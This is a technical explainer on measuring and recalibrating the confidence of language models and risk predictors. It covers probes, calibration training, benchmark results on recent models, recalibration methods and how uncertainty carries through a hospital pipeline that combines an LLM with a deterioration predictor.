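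Probes don't necessarily give much better confidences than the model's outputs. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) compared two probes with four confidence measures based on outputs. After a simple recalibration, the better probe had a Brier score of 0.184, while the output-based measures had Brier scores from 0.187 to 0.198.

A probe may also learn which questions are hard without learning which answers are wrong. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested this early in the model's reasoning, before it had answered. Once the comparison took question difficulty into account, the activations added little to predictions across different questions. They could still help separate a right answer from a wrong one to the same question, which most confidence methods failed to do in the tests by Xia and colleagues.

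*Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* cites 2025 work by Orgad and colleagues in which probes transferred between similar tasks but failed on very different ones. A probe trained on trivia could therefore fail on clinical notes.

A probe can sometimes find information that the model's stated confidence lacks. *Not One Belief* (2026) describes an experiment by Miao and Ungar, who looked for two directions in a model's activations, one that predicts accuracy and one that determines stated confidence. The two were nearly at right angles, so a change along one would barely affect the other. The paper also describes an experiment by Kumaran in which stated confidence predicted whether a model would later commit to its answer or abstain better than it predicted whether the answer was correct.

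### Training a model to state calibrated confidence

Part of the miscalibration comes from training. Developers first train a model to predict text, then train it further to follow instructions. For the six models that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested, this second stage raised accuracy by an average of 3.7 percentage points but raised the ECE of the token probabilities by 0.13. Using the chat format added another 0.03.

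Later training often uses reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many answers, a program gives each one a reward, and the training makes highly rewarded answers more likely. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, any guess that might be right has a higher average reward than "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right gets 0.1 on average, while "I don't know" gets 0. The reward also doesn't depend on stated confidence, so a wrong answer given with 99% confidence gets the same reward as one given with 10% confidence.

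A proper scoring rule can fix this. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, describe a method called RLCR, which uses the reward

R = z − (c − z)²

where z is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, and c is the stated confidence. The second term is the Brier score of that answer. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, the average reward is 0.36 at a confidence of 0.6, 0.27 at 0.9 and 0.20 at 1. The model does best by stating the true probability. The 10% guess still earns 0.01 on average if its stated confidence is 0.1, but loses 0.63 if its stated confidence is 0.9.

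The first term is necessary because, with the Brier score alone, a model could get a perfect score by always giving an obviously wrong answer with a confidence of 0. With both terms, that answer earns 0, and a correct answer with a confidence of 1 earns 1.

This reward can improve calibration without improving the ranking. When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with it, ECE fell but AUROC did not rise. Before training, the model almost always stated high confidence, with fewer than 5% of responses below 0.5. Reinforcement learning can only reward what the model produces, so it could rarely reinforce low confidence. After training, average confidence was only 9.7% lower on a hard set of mathematics problems than on an easier set, although accuracy was 39.1% lower.

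They add a training stage before the reinforcement learning to get the model to use the whole range of confidences. They sample 50 responses to each question and give each response a target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and that response's result, which is 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If 30 of the 50 are right, the success rate is 0.6, so the right responses get a target of 0.8 and the wrong ones get 0.3. The average target is still 0.6. The model learns the confidence from all the responses but the reasoning only from the correct ones. Across 16 benchmarks and five reinforcement-learning methods, this stage improved calibration and ranking while accuracy stayed about the same.

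Calibration training requires access to the model's weights and many questions whose answers a program can check. A hospital using a closed model would have to rely on the developer to do it.

### Measurements on recent models

ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 200 private multiple-choice questions, with three runs each. The questions covered physical reasoning, exact arithmetic, single words from well-known books, and facts the models had no way of knowing, such as the colour of a particular kiosk on a particular day. Brier scores ranged from 0.103 for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview to 0.367 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. One person with internet access and a minute per question scored 0.105.

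Five models had worse Brier scores than 0.1875, the expected score for someone who guesses at random and always states 25%. This baseline is too strict for some models, because the Brier score also depends on accuracy. A model that is right 67% of the time and always states 67% would score 0.22. Claude Opus 4.1 had that accuracy and scored 0.191, so it missed the baseline but did better than if it had always stated 67%. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, far worse than the 0.247 it would have scored by always stating its accuracy of 55%.

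In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) gave six models a harder task, closer to reading a patient's record. Each model searched a folder of invented financial documents to answer 41 questions, three times each, and stated its confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. When the folder held only the relevant documents, GPT-5.6 Sol gave all 123 answers a confidence of 90 or more, with an average of 98.5, but only 83% were correct. Claude Fable 5 gave 97 of its answers a confidence of 90 or more. Those 97 had an average confidence of 94.5, and 95% were correct.

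Some of the apparent overconfidence in this audit came from the grader, which marked correct answers wrong if they used an unlisted date format or abbreviation. When the full folder was available, 72% of the answers marked wrong had a confidence of at least 80. A provisional regrading reduced that share to about 50%.

The gap between confidence and accuracy was much wider when a model predicted its success at solving open research problems. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometry that it gave at least a 50% chance of resolving. After they removed unclear or already solved problems, 87 remained. The model's average prediction was 62%, but it solved only nine, or 10%. The Brier score was 0.351 and the ECE 0.513. Selecting problems this way probably widened the gap,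 because a high prediction is more likely than a low one to be an overestimate.

In a preregistered study, Michael and colleagues tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. One set, LifeEval, asked the models to guess a person's age at death from their sex and an age they had already reached, and to state the probability that the guess was within a given number of years. US life tables provide the true probability, so no grader is needed. For a margin of one year, the models stated an average probability of 34% when the true figure was 10%. For a margin of 20 years, they stated 81% when it was 92%. Their confidence was too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones because it varied less than the true probability did.

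Newer models are still overconfident. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol check 9,852 texts for five types of error and give a probability with each verdict. Its average confidence was 16 percentage points above its accuracy, and its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.157. It gave 88% of its verdicts a confidence of at least 0.9, and those verdicts included 69% of its mistakes. A hospital that used such a model to check summaries would miss most of the model's mistakes if it reviewed only verdicts with confidence below 0.9.

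Models can also err in opposite directions on the same task. In *AgentTime* (2026), models estimated the scores their own programs would get on hidden tests. GPT-5.6 Sol consistently overestimated its scores and sometimes predicted about 95% for programs that scored below 50%. Claude Opus 5 usually underestimated its scores, typically by more than 10 percentage points. These were estimates of a score rather than probabilities of being correct, but they suggest that subtracting the same amount from every model's confidence would not work.

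### Ranking often survives overconfidence

A model's stated confidence can be far too high and still rank answers usefully. In the study of open conjectures, the model solved 5% of the problems it had rated between 50% and 59%, and three of the eight it had rated between 80% and 89%. The AUROC was 0.714, but this figure is imprecise because only nine problems were solved. A mathematician with time for ten problems would do better to start with those the model rated highest than to choose at random.

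In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) found that a model's stated confidence can help estimate its overall accuracy even when the model is overconfident. On a set of questions with images, all eight models they tested were overconfident, by between 10 and 60 percentage points. On text questions, they grouped GPT-5.5's answers by stated confidence and checked a random sample from each group, with larger samples from larger groups. With 200 checked answers, the typical error in the estimate of overall accuracy was 2.5 percentage points, compared with about 2.8 for an ordinary random sample of the same size. The method needs the groups to differ in accuracy, but the stated confidences do not have to be calibrated.

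A model's stated confidence does not always rank correct answers above wrong ones. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested whether models could identify the answer written by a teenager. The correlation between stated confidence and correctness was 0.12 for Claude Fable 5, about zero for GPT-5.6 Sol and −0.14 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which stated slightly higher confidence when it was wrong. The hospital therefore has to measure the AUROC on its own questions before using stated confidence to choose which answers a person should check.

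### When stated confidence is useful

The main advantages of stated confidence are that it works with closed models that provide neither token probabilities nor activations, and that it needs at most one extra model call, compared with about ten for semantic entropy.

Stated confidence can also be better calibrated than token probabilities. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) compared the two on 554 decisions by GPT-4.1, an older model. The two ranked the decisions about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.65 and 0.64, but the ECE was 0.15 for stated confidence and 0.44 for token probability. Token probabilities did better in the African-language results, so neither method is always better.

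One disadvantage is that stated confidences cluster. On LifeEval, 91% of the confidences from ordinary chat models were multiples of 5%, compared with 61% for models trained to reason at length before answering. In the ConfidenceBench test, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave nearly all its answers a confidence near 25% or above 80%. If hundreds of answers have the same confidence, a threshold will send either all of them or none of them to a person.

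Sánchez's results with the full folder of documents show how much this matters. Suppose the pipeline accepts answers with a confidence of at least 90 and sends the rest to a person. The published figures give these counts for two of the models:

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers accepted | 118 | 81 |
| Errors among them | 22 | 9 |
| Answers sent to a person | 5 | 37 |
| Errors among them | 4 | 14 |

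The counts exclude four Claude Fable 5 answers that had no numerical confidence. The threshold catches 14 of Claude Fable 5's 23 remaining errors, but only 4 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 26. A higher threshold might catch more of GPT-5.6 Sol's errors, but only if that model's confidences between 90 and 100 distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

The other disadvantage is sensitivity to the prompt, so the hospital should fix the exact wording before it collects labelled cases and repeat the calibration test whenever it changes the prompt or the model.

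## Recalibrating both signals to a common probability scale

For one patient, the hospital might have a predicted risk of 0.7 and a language-model answer with a semantic entropy of 0.9 bits. These numbers cannot be compared because an entropy is not a probability. Recalibration replaces each score with the frequency of a defined event among labelled cases with similar scores. If staff check 200 answers with an entropy near 0.9 bits and find 140 correct, that entropy corresponds to a 70% chance of being correct.

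Both numbers are now 0.7, but one is the chance that the patient deteriorates and the other is the chance that an answer is right. To compare them, the hospital has to convert both to the probability of the same event. Suppose the language model answered "new confusion" with an entropy near 0.9 bits for 200 patients, and 30 of them deteriorated within 24 hours. That output corresponds to a 15% risk of deterioration.

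The labelled cases used to fit the recalibration function must be separate from the predictor's training data, and checking the result requires a third set. *From Uncertainty to Precision* (2024) recommends this three-way split because the recalibration function can also overfit.

### Five methods

Most methods work with the log-odds of the raw probability p, L = ln(p / (1 − p)). The logistic function σ turns log-odds back into a probability.

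| Method | Recalibrated probability | What it fits | Effect on ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | σ(L / T) | One number | None |
| Platt scaling | σ(aL + b) | Two numbers | None if a is positive |
| Beta calibration | σ(a ln p − b ln(1 − p) + c) | Three numbers | None if a and b are positive |
| Isotonic regression | A rising step function | The height of each step | Creates ties |
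| Venn–Abers | Two isotonic fits, merged | Two step functions per new case | Can create ties |

The T in temperature scaling is unrelated to the temperature setting for sampling text. Platt scaling also works with scores that are not probabilities, such as entropy. If entropy replaces L, the fitted a is normally negative, because higher entropy means a lower chance of being correct.

Isotonic regression sorts the labelled cases by raw score and merges neighbouring groups whenever the higher-scoring group has the lower observed rate. If answers at 0.7 are right 70% of the time and an equal number at 0.8 are right 60% of the time, both get 0.65. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) notes that the method can correct any distortion that keeps the order of the cases, but overfits more easily.

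Venn–Abers adds the new case to the calibration set twice, once labelled 0 and once labelled 1, and runs isotonic regression each time. The two resulting probabilities, p₀ and p₁, are combined as p₁ / (1 − p₀ + p₁). If only ten calibration answers have the same score as the new one, eight of them are right, and isotonic regression does not pool them with other scores, then p₀ is 8/11 = 0.73, p₁ is 9/11 = 0.82 and the combined value is 0.75. The gap between p₀ and p₁ shows how little data supports the estimate. *Venn-Abers Predictors* (2012) introduced the method because isotonic regression sometimes produces poorly calibrated probabilities. The method's guarantee applies to the pair of probabilities, not to the combined value, and requires new cases to come from the same population as the calibration set.

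Recalibration methods with fewer parameters generally need fewer labelled cases. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, recalibrated the stated confidences of 11 small models on two sets of questions, using 200 labelled questions from each set. Isotonic regression reduced an average of 20 distinct confidence levels to about five, and in the worst cases to one, while Platt scaling kept them all.

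### Stated confidences near 0.95 that are right 80% of the time

Suppose the hospital checks 1,000 answers from its language model. The stated confidences are all between 0.90 and 0.99, but only 800 answers are right.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Share right | Temperature scaling | Platt scaling | Beta or isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 200 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| 0.95 | 600 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
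| 0.99 | 200 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.85 |

The best temperature is about 2.25. A stated confidence of 0.95 has L = 2.94, so temperature scaling lowers it to σ(2.94 / 2.25) = 0.79. Platt scaling gives a = 0.26 and b = 0.60. Beta calibration matches the observed rates exactly because it fits three parameters to three groups. It would not match exactly with more varied data.

With the beta or isotonic values, the expected calibration error falls from 0.148 to zero on these answers, and the Brier score falls from 0.181 to 0.159. Assigning every answer a confidence of 0.80 would give a Brier score of 0.160, so the stated confidences were hardly more useful than the overall accuracy. Recalibration leaves the AUROC at 0.55. With an acceptance threshold of 0.9, the pipeline accepts all 1,000 answers before recalibration, including 200 errors, and none afterwards.

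### Which method to choose

Temperature scaling cannot move a probability across 0.5, and this limitation matters for language models. Shen proves that if every confidence is above 0.5 and accuracy is below 0.5, then at any temperature the calibration error stays above 0.5 minus the accuracy. Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, answered about a quarter of one set of science questions correctly. Temperature scaling lowered its calibration error from 0.687 to 0.262, while Platt scaling lowered it to 0.030. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) reports the same pattern for Llama 3.2 3B on factual questions, where temperature scaling lowered the error from 0.568 to 0.302 and Platt scaling lowered it to 0.008.

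Wang and colleagues nevertheless favour temperature scaling, because it preserves the ranking and avoids the bunching near the base rate that they found with other methods. But Platt scaling also preserves the ranking when a is positive, and it gave better Brier scores in their tests (0.157 against 0.249 for GPT-5-mini's stated confidence). Calibration should produce bunching when the original confidences barely separate right answers from wrong ones.

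*CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of recalibration methods for predictors, covering nearly 2,000 combinations of model and dataset. It ranks methods by how much they improve the Brier score. For yes-or-no outcomes, Platt scaling, beta calibration and quadratic scaling, which adds an L² term to Platt scaling, did best on average. Methods that sort predictions into bins often made the predictions worse.

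Some software implements Platt scaling as σ(ap + b), using the probability p itself instead of its log-odds. The log-odds version leaves an already calibrated probability unchanged when a = 1 and b = 0. No values of a and b do this in the σ(ap + b) version, which is one reason *Classifier Calibration* (2021) gives for preferring beta calibration. In tests by Berta and colleagues on older tabular models, the σ(ap + b) version made predictions worse.

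In *Classifier Calibration at Scale*, Manokhin and Grønhaug (2026) tested 21 types of predictor on tabular data and found that Venn–Abers lowered the log score by 14.2% on average, compared with 13.7% for beta calibration and 9.8% for Platt scaling. Berta and colleagues, by contrast, found that Venn–Abers barely improved tabular predictors. The results may differ because the studies used different measures. Manokhin and Grønhaug averaged the log score, which a few very bad predictions can dominate, whereas Berta and colleagues counted how often each method beat the others. Beta calibration did well in both studies, so it is a reasonable first choice for the hospital's predictor.

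Recalibration can also make a good predictor worse. In Manokhin and Grønhaug's tests, the boosted-tree package CatBoost and the foundation model TabICL usually had better log scores without it. Part of the loss may come from training on fewer cases, since some had to be set aside for calibration. The hospital should therefore include the uncalibrated predictor in its comparison.

### Turning several language-model signals into one confidence

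A small supervised model can recalibrate several signals at once. Its inputs are the signals for each answer, and its label is whether the answer was right. With stated confidence c and semantic entropy H, a logistic regression might give

confidence = σ(0.5 + 0.3 × ln(c / (1 − c)) − 0.6 × H)

A stated confidence of 0.95 becomes 0.80 if the entropy is zero, 0.70 if it is 0.9 bits and 0.55 if it is 2 bits. Answer length can also be an input, as in one of the baselines in *Pinocchio* (2026).

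*Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) used a more flexible model with five inputs. The open-weight language model gpt-oss-20b marked 4,562 short answers to school science questions as correct or incorrect, and 70.4% of its marks agreed with the human labels. Three inputs came from gpt-oss-20b: its stated confidence, the token probability of its mark, and the mark's agreement with marks sampled at five temperatures. The fourth was how mixed the human labels were within groups of student answers with similar meanings, and the fifth was the length of the student's answer.

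A random forest, which averaged 500 decision trees, combined the five inputs, and Platt scaling recalibrated its output. The forest was trained on 10% of the answers and tested on the other 90%. It estimated the probability that the student's answer was correct, so a mark of "incorrect" with a confidence of 0.8 was entered as 0.2. Each single signal was also recalibrated with Platt scaling to make the comparison fair.

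| Confidence | Brier score | ECE | Largest gap in any bin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.194 | 0.051 | 0.259 |
| Token probability | 0.218 | 0.096 | 0.221 |
| Agreement between samples | 0.186 | 0.029 | 0.279 |
| Combined, without the human-label input | 0.172 | 0.066 | 0.155 |
| Combined, with the human-label input | 0.138 | 0.044 | 0.100 |

Sending the 40% of marks with the lowest combined confidence to a person raised accuracy on the rest to about 90%. Agreement had the lowest ECE but also the largest gap in a single bin, so it was badly calibrated over one range of confidences despite its good average. Most of the improvement in Brier score came from adding the human-label input. The study covers one language model and one dataset, so the size of the gain could be quite different on clinical notes.

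*LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to content moderation, where a language model decides whether a post breaks a rule. The model answered with one digit, which stood for "no", "yes", "the evidence is inconclusive" or "the rule is inconclusive". A ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty on large weights, then predicted whether the decision was right from measures of the token probabilities, the stated confidence, and flags for the two inconclusive answers. Either a sigmoid function or isotonic regression turned the ridge regression's output into a probability.

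They tested it on 1,680 English texts and 1,500 videos in 12 languages. The pipeline sent decisions with low confidence to a reviewer, and a review cost about 64% as much as a missed error. These results compare the combined confidence with the best single measure of token probability:

| Content and model | AUROC, single | AUROC, combined | Cost, single | Cost, combined | Cost with no review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
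| Texts, GPT-4o-mini | 0.84 | 0.93 | $132 | $38 | $127 |
| Texts, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.82 | 0.88 | $122 | $77 | $127 |
| Videos, GPT-4o-mini | 0.84 | 0.89 | $37 | $22 | $42 |
| Videos, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.75 | 0.68 | $51 | $40 | $42 |
| Videos, Llama 3.2 11B | 0.71 | 0.71 | $38 | $39 | $42 |

The method clearly helped on texts but gave mixed results on videos. The training set had about 800 cases for videos, compared with 3,500 for texts, and each video test set contained only 45 errors, so small differences in the video results mean little. On texts, removing the token probabilities usually raised costs most, while removing the flags had a clear effect for two Gemini models. The hospital could create similar flags by allowing the answers "not stated" and "the notes conflict". These flags would also show the reviewer why a case needs attention.

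### What recalibration cannot do

Recalibrating a single score adds no information about which outputs are right, because at best it preserves their ranking. In Shen's tests, Gemma 3 12B got 89% of the science questions right, but its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.51, so even perfect recalibration could not have made that confidence useful for finding the errors. Combining signals can improve the ranking because each new signal may add information.

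A good overall fit can also hide opposite errors in subgroups. Suppose the predictor gives a risk of 0.20 to 500 surgical patients, of whom 10% deteriorate, and to 500 medical patients, of whom 30% deteriorate. The overall rate is 20%, so a recalibration function that uses only the score would leave the 0.20 unchanged. The hospital could add the ward as an input, or fit a separate function for each ward if every ward has enough labelled cases.

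The fitted function applies only to the model version, prompt and population that produced the calibration set. For Qwen2.5-7B, Shen's best temperature was 0.97 on science questions and 8.94 on questions about common misconceptions. Using one temperature for all models and both question sets gave an average calibration error of 0.157, while fitting one for each model and question set gave 0.072. For five models, Shen also chose a threshold on the science questions that kept errors among accepted answers to 20%. With the same thresholds, the error rate on the misconception questions exceeded that limit by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points.

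Rewording the prompt made less difference in Shen's test of three models, changing accuracy by at most four points. The test was small, so the hospital should still refit the function after any change to the prompt. It also needs to monitor for changes it did not make, such as a new kind of patient.

### When the base rate changes

One kind of change has a simple correction. Suppose the hospital fitted its predictor where 5% of patients deteriorate and now uses it on a unit where 15% do. The correction is

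new odds = old odds × (new base-rate odds / old base-rate odds)

The base-rate odds rise from 1:19 to 3:17, a factor of 3.35. A predicted risk of 0.30 has odds of 0.43, and multiplying them by 3.35 gives odds of 1.44, or a risk of 0.59. A risk of 0.05 becomes 0.15. The ranking doesn't change because the factor is the same for everyone. With more than two classes, the pipeline multiplies each class's probability by the ratio of its new base rate to its old one, then rescales the results to sum to 1, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) explains.

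The formula assumes that the two units differ only in the proportion of patients who deteriorate, and that patients with the same outcome have the same distribution of measurements on both units. *Shift Happens* (2021) distinguishes this from a change in which the mix of patients differs but the risk for any given set of measurements stays the same. If the new unit simply has more patients with high lactate, the predictor may already give them the right risks, and the correction would make those risks too high. A small set of labelled cases from the new unit can show which situation applies.

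The correction also carries over any existing miscalibration. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) points out that the correction doesn't change the size of an error in the log-odds, although the error in probability may grow or shrink. If the predictor gives 0.02 when the true risk is 0.01, the correction changes these to 0.064 and 0.033, so the gap grows from one percentage point to about three. The hospital should therefore recalibrate on the old population before correcting for the new one.

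The same formula is useful when developers change the base rate on purpose. Bachar and colleagues removed some correct decisions before fitting their model, because errors were rare. If the hospital trained its predictor on equal numbers of patients who did and did not deteriorate, the predicted risks would be far too high for a ward where only 5% do. Dividing the predicted odds by 19 corrects this and turns a predicted risk of 0.70 into 0.11.

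## Carrying uncertainty from one component into the next

The hospital needs to know how likely the final output is to be right. Recalibration can make each component's confidence match how often that component is right, but it does not establish how reliable the two are together. When the components run in series, the first's output becomes part of the second's input, so a mistake in the first can cause a mistake in the second.

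### Why calibrated confidences cannot be multiplied

Suppose the language model extracts infection status correctly for 90% of patients, and the predictor that uses it gives the right class for 80%. Multiplying gives 0.72, but this is the probability that both are right only if their successes are unrelated. Lin and colleagues prove that calibration does not make the product correct, using a two-step process in which one fair coin decides both steps:

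- If both steps succeed on heads, each succeeds half the time, so a constant confidence of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated for each. The product is 0.25, but the probability that both succeed is 0.5.
- If the first step succeeds on heads and the second on tails, a confidence of 0.5 is still calibrated for each and the product is still 0.25. But the steps never succeed together, so the true probability is 0.

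The product leaves out the correlation ρ between the two successes. For steps that succeed with probabilities p₁ and p₂,

P(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

The second term is the covariance. For accuracies of 0.9 and 0.8 and a correlation of 0.3, it is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.036, which raises the probability that both components are correct from 0.72 to 0.756. A positive correlation is plausible in the hospital because a badly kept record can have both confusing notes and missing measurements. The true probability must lie between 0.70 and 0.80 whatever the correlation, so the error from multiplying the two accuracies is small when both components are accurate.

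Multiplication does work if the second number is the accuracy of the second component among cases where the first was right. The hospital could measure this on 1,000 labelled patients:

| | Predictor right | Predictor wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction right | 756 | 144 | 900 |
| Extraction wrong | 44 | 56 | 100 |

The predictor is right for 756 of the 900 patients with a correct extraction, or 84%, and 0.90 × 0.84 = 0.756. It is also right for 44 patients whose infection status was extracted wrongly. If the hospital cares only about the final class, it should use the probability of 0.80 from the column totals. Multiplying step accuracies assumes that an error in any step makes the final result wrong.

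The error can grow in longer pipelines. Lin and colleagues show that a step's accuracy after an error-free start differs from its overall accuracy by

ρ × √(p(1 − p)) × √((1 − R) / R)

where R is the probability that all earlier steps succeeded and ρ is now the correlation between this step's success and an error-free start. With ρ = 0.1 and p = 0.8, the difference is 0.013 if R is 0.9 but 0.08 if R is 0.2.

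They also measured the correlation. In chains of linked questions, it was clearly above zero in only one of four conditions, and only just. In ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, it was positive for both models tested, and the product of step accuracies was too low for all but the shortest sequences. Positive correlation makes the product too low, so if a product of stated confidences is far too high, the likely cause is overconfidence in the individual steps.

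### From the predictor to the language model

Suppose a nurse asks a question about a patient in ordinary language. The language model picks out the measurements, sends them to the predictor and writes an answer based on the result. Lymperopoulos and Sarathy (2025), in *Tools in the Loop*, derived the entropy of the final answer in such a system. They call the predictor a tool, meaning a program that the language model can call. The derivation uses four symbols:

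- x is the prompt.
- a is the tool call, here the measurements sent to the predictor.
- z is the tool's output, here the predicted class.
- y is the final answer.

It assumes that the answer depends on the tool call only through the tool's output, and that the entropy of the tool's output, H(z | a), is known. The first assumption gives

p(y, z, a | x) = p(a | x) × p(z | a) × p(y | z, x)

The joint entropy of a, z and y can then be written in two ways, working forwards from the tool call or backwards from the answer:

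H(y, z, a | x) = H(a | x) + H(z | a) + H(y | z, x)

H(y, z, a | x) = H(y | x) + H(a | x, y) + H(z | x, y, a)

Setting them equal gives the entropy of the answer:

H(y | x) = H(a | x) + H(z | a) + H(y | z, x) − H(a | x, y) − H(z | x, y, a)

The three positive terms add up the uncertainty from each step. The two negative terms remove uncertainty that does not affect the answer. For example, uncertainty about whether the language model will send a lactate of 2.0 or 2.1 should not count if the answer is the same either way.

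The negative terms are very hard to compute because they require a sum over every tool call the language model could have written. Lymperopoulos and Sarathy therefore propose a shortcut for what they call a strong tool. They assume that the answer almost reveals the tool's output, so H(z | x, y, a) is near zero. They also assume that the prompt already contains everything needed for the tool call, so knowing the answer says little more about it and the two terms in a cancel. This leaves

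H(y | x) ≈ H(y | z, x) + H(z | a)

The first term comes from sampling N answers with the tool's output held fixed:

H(y | z, x) ≈ −(1/N) Σ log p(yᵢ | z, x)

For semantic entropy, the average runs over the K groups of answers instead:

H(C | z, x) ≈ −(1/K) Σ log p(group j | z, x)

The paper prints both estimators without the minus signs. Without them, less likely answers would lower the uncertainty score instead of raising it.

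The shortcut can overstate the uncertainty in the final answer. Suppose the predictor's yes-or-no class is right with probability 0.80, and the language model relays that class correctly with probability 0.95 and otherwise flips it. The predictor's entropy is 0.72 bits and the language model's is 0.29 bits. The shortcut adds them to get 1.01 bits, but a yes-or-no answer can have at most 1 bit of entropy.

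The final answer is right if both components are right, or if the language model flips a wrong class:

0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.77

An answer with probabilities of 0.77 and 0.23 has an entropy of 0.78 bits. The missing 0.23 bits are the H(z | x, y, a) term, which is not zero here because an answer of "will deteriorate" could be a "will not" that was flipped.

The shortcut therefore gives an uncertainty score that can rank cases, but the hospital would have to recalibrate it on labelled answers to get a probability. If the language model relays every class with the same reliability, the shortcut adds the same 0.29 bits to every case, so it ranks them exactly as the predictor's entropy does. It can improve on the predictor's entropy only if the language model's reliability varies between patients.

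Lymperopoulos and Sarathy tested the shortcut on questions about iris species and diabetes treatment. They generated 150 artificial cases for each topic and used GPT-4o to turn them into questions that could be answered only by classifying the flower or patient. The table gives the AUROC of the semantic-entropy version of each score for separating right answers from wrong ones.

| Task and model | Answer only | Tool only | Full expression | Shortcut |
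|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris, Llama 3 8B | 0.62 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Iris, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Iris, Mistral 7B | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Diabetes, Llama 3 8B | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| Diabetes, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Diabetes, Mistral 7B | 0.52 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.78 |

The shortcut did better than the language model's own entropy in every case, so ignoring the predictor's uncertainty is a mistake. The shortcut's advantage over the tool's entropy was smaller and disappeared for Mistral on the diabetes questions. The full expression did worse than the shortcut, probably because small models fitted to only 30 examples had to estimate its negative terms.

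A third test replaced the predictor with a document search. The search assigned probabilities to five documents and drew one at random, which the language model then used to answer a yes-or-no question. The shortcut's AUROC was 0.65 to 0.68, compared with 0.63 to 0.67 for the search alone. For Mistral, a simpler score based on the probabilities of its sampled answers reached 0.71. The strong-tool conditions fit this task less well because a document rarely determines the answer by itself.

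These results are weak evidence about how well the approach would work in a hospital. The models were small, and each of the two tool tasks had only 120 test questions. The "classifier" was a lookup table with artificial uncertainty. For half the cases it drew a class at random, and for the rest it gave the correct class a high probability. Its entropy therefore identified the unreliable cases almost exactly, whereas a trained predictor can be confidently wrong.

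The shortcut also leaves out mistakes in the tool call. If the language model reads a lactate of 12 as 1.2, the predictor may return a confident low risk, and both remaining terms will be small. The hospital can avoid this by sending measurements to the predictor directly from its database.

Even when the predictor's probability is right, the language model may describe it badly. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) found that language models were generally consistent but miscalibrated when putting likelihood and uncertainty into words, and concluded that better upstream statistics alone would not fix this. A simple precaution is to have ordinary software insert the recalibrated risk into the answer as a number.

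### From the language model to the predictor

In the other direction, the language model extracts a feature from the notes and the predictor uses it. Suppose the predictor gives a patient a risk of 0.40 with an infection and 0.10 without one, and the probability that an infection is present is 0.9. The combined risk is the average over both possibilities:

P(deterioration) = 0.9 × 0.40 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.37

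For a feature f with any number of possible values, the rule is

P(Y = 1 | x, notes) = Σ P(f | x, notes) × P(Y = 1 | x, f)

where x now stands for the patient's measurements. Passing on only "infection: yes" would give 0.40. That is close to 0.37, but it would also give 0.40 if the probability of infection were 0.51, when the average is 0.25. The predictor has no way of telling a near-certain extraction from a near-tie.

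The 0.9 has to be the probability that the patient has an infection, not the probability that the notes mention one. It should also account for the measurements, since a high temperature makes infection more likely. The hospital can get such a probability by recalibrating the language model's signals against confirmed infections, with the main measurements as extra inputs.

It may seem simpler to give the predictor 0.9 as the value of the infection feature. Statisticians call the general approach of replacing an uncertain input with its expected value regression calibration. *Bias-corrected Cox regression with AI-extracted covariates via calibration summary statistics* (2026) notes that it is only approximate in non-linear models, and that the error depends on how curved the model is and how large the measurement error is. The result for this patient depends on the type of predictor:

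| Probability of infection | Average of the two risks | Logistic regression given the probability | Decision tree given the probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.10 or 0.40 |

The tree does badly because it learned from values of 0 and 1 and splits somewhere between them. It treats 0.9 as a definite yes, and the result for 0.5 depends on which side of the split it falls on.

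All of this assumes that the predictor was trained on true infection status. If it was trained on the language model's extracted answers instead, its predictions already account for errors in those answers. Suppose 90% of the patients marked as infected really were. About 37% of similar marked patients would then deteriorate, so the predictor would learn a risk of 0.37 for them. Averaging again would adjust for the same uncertainty twice.

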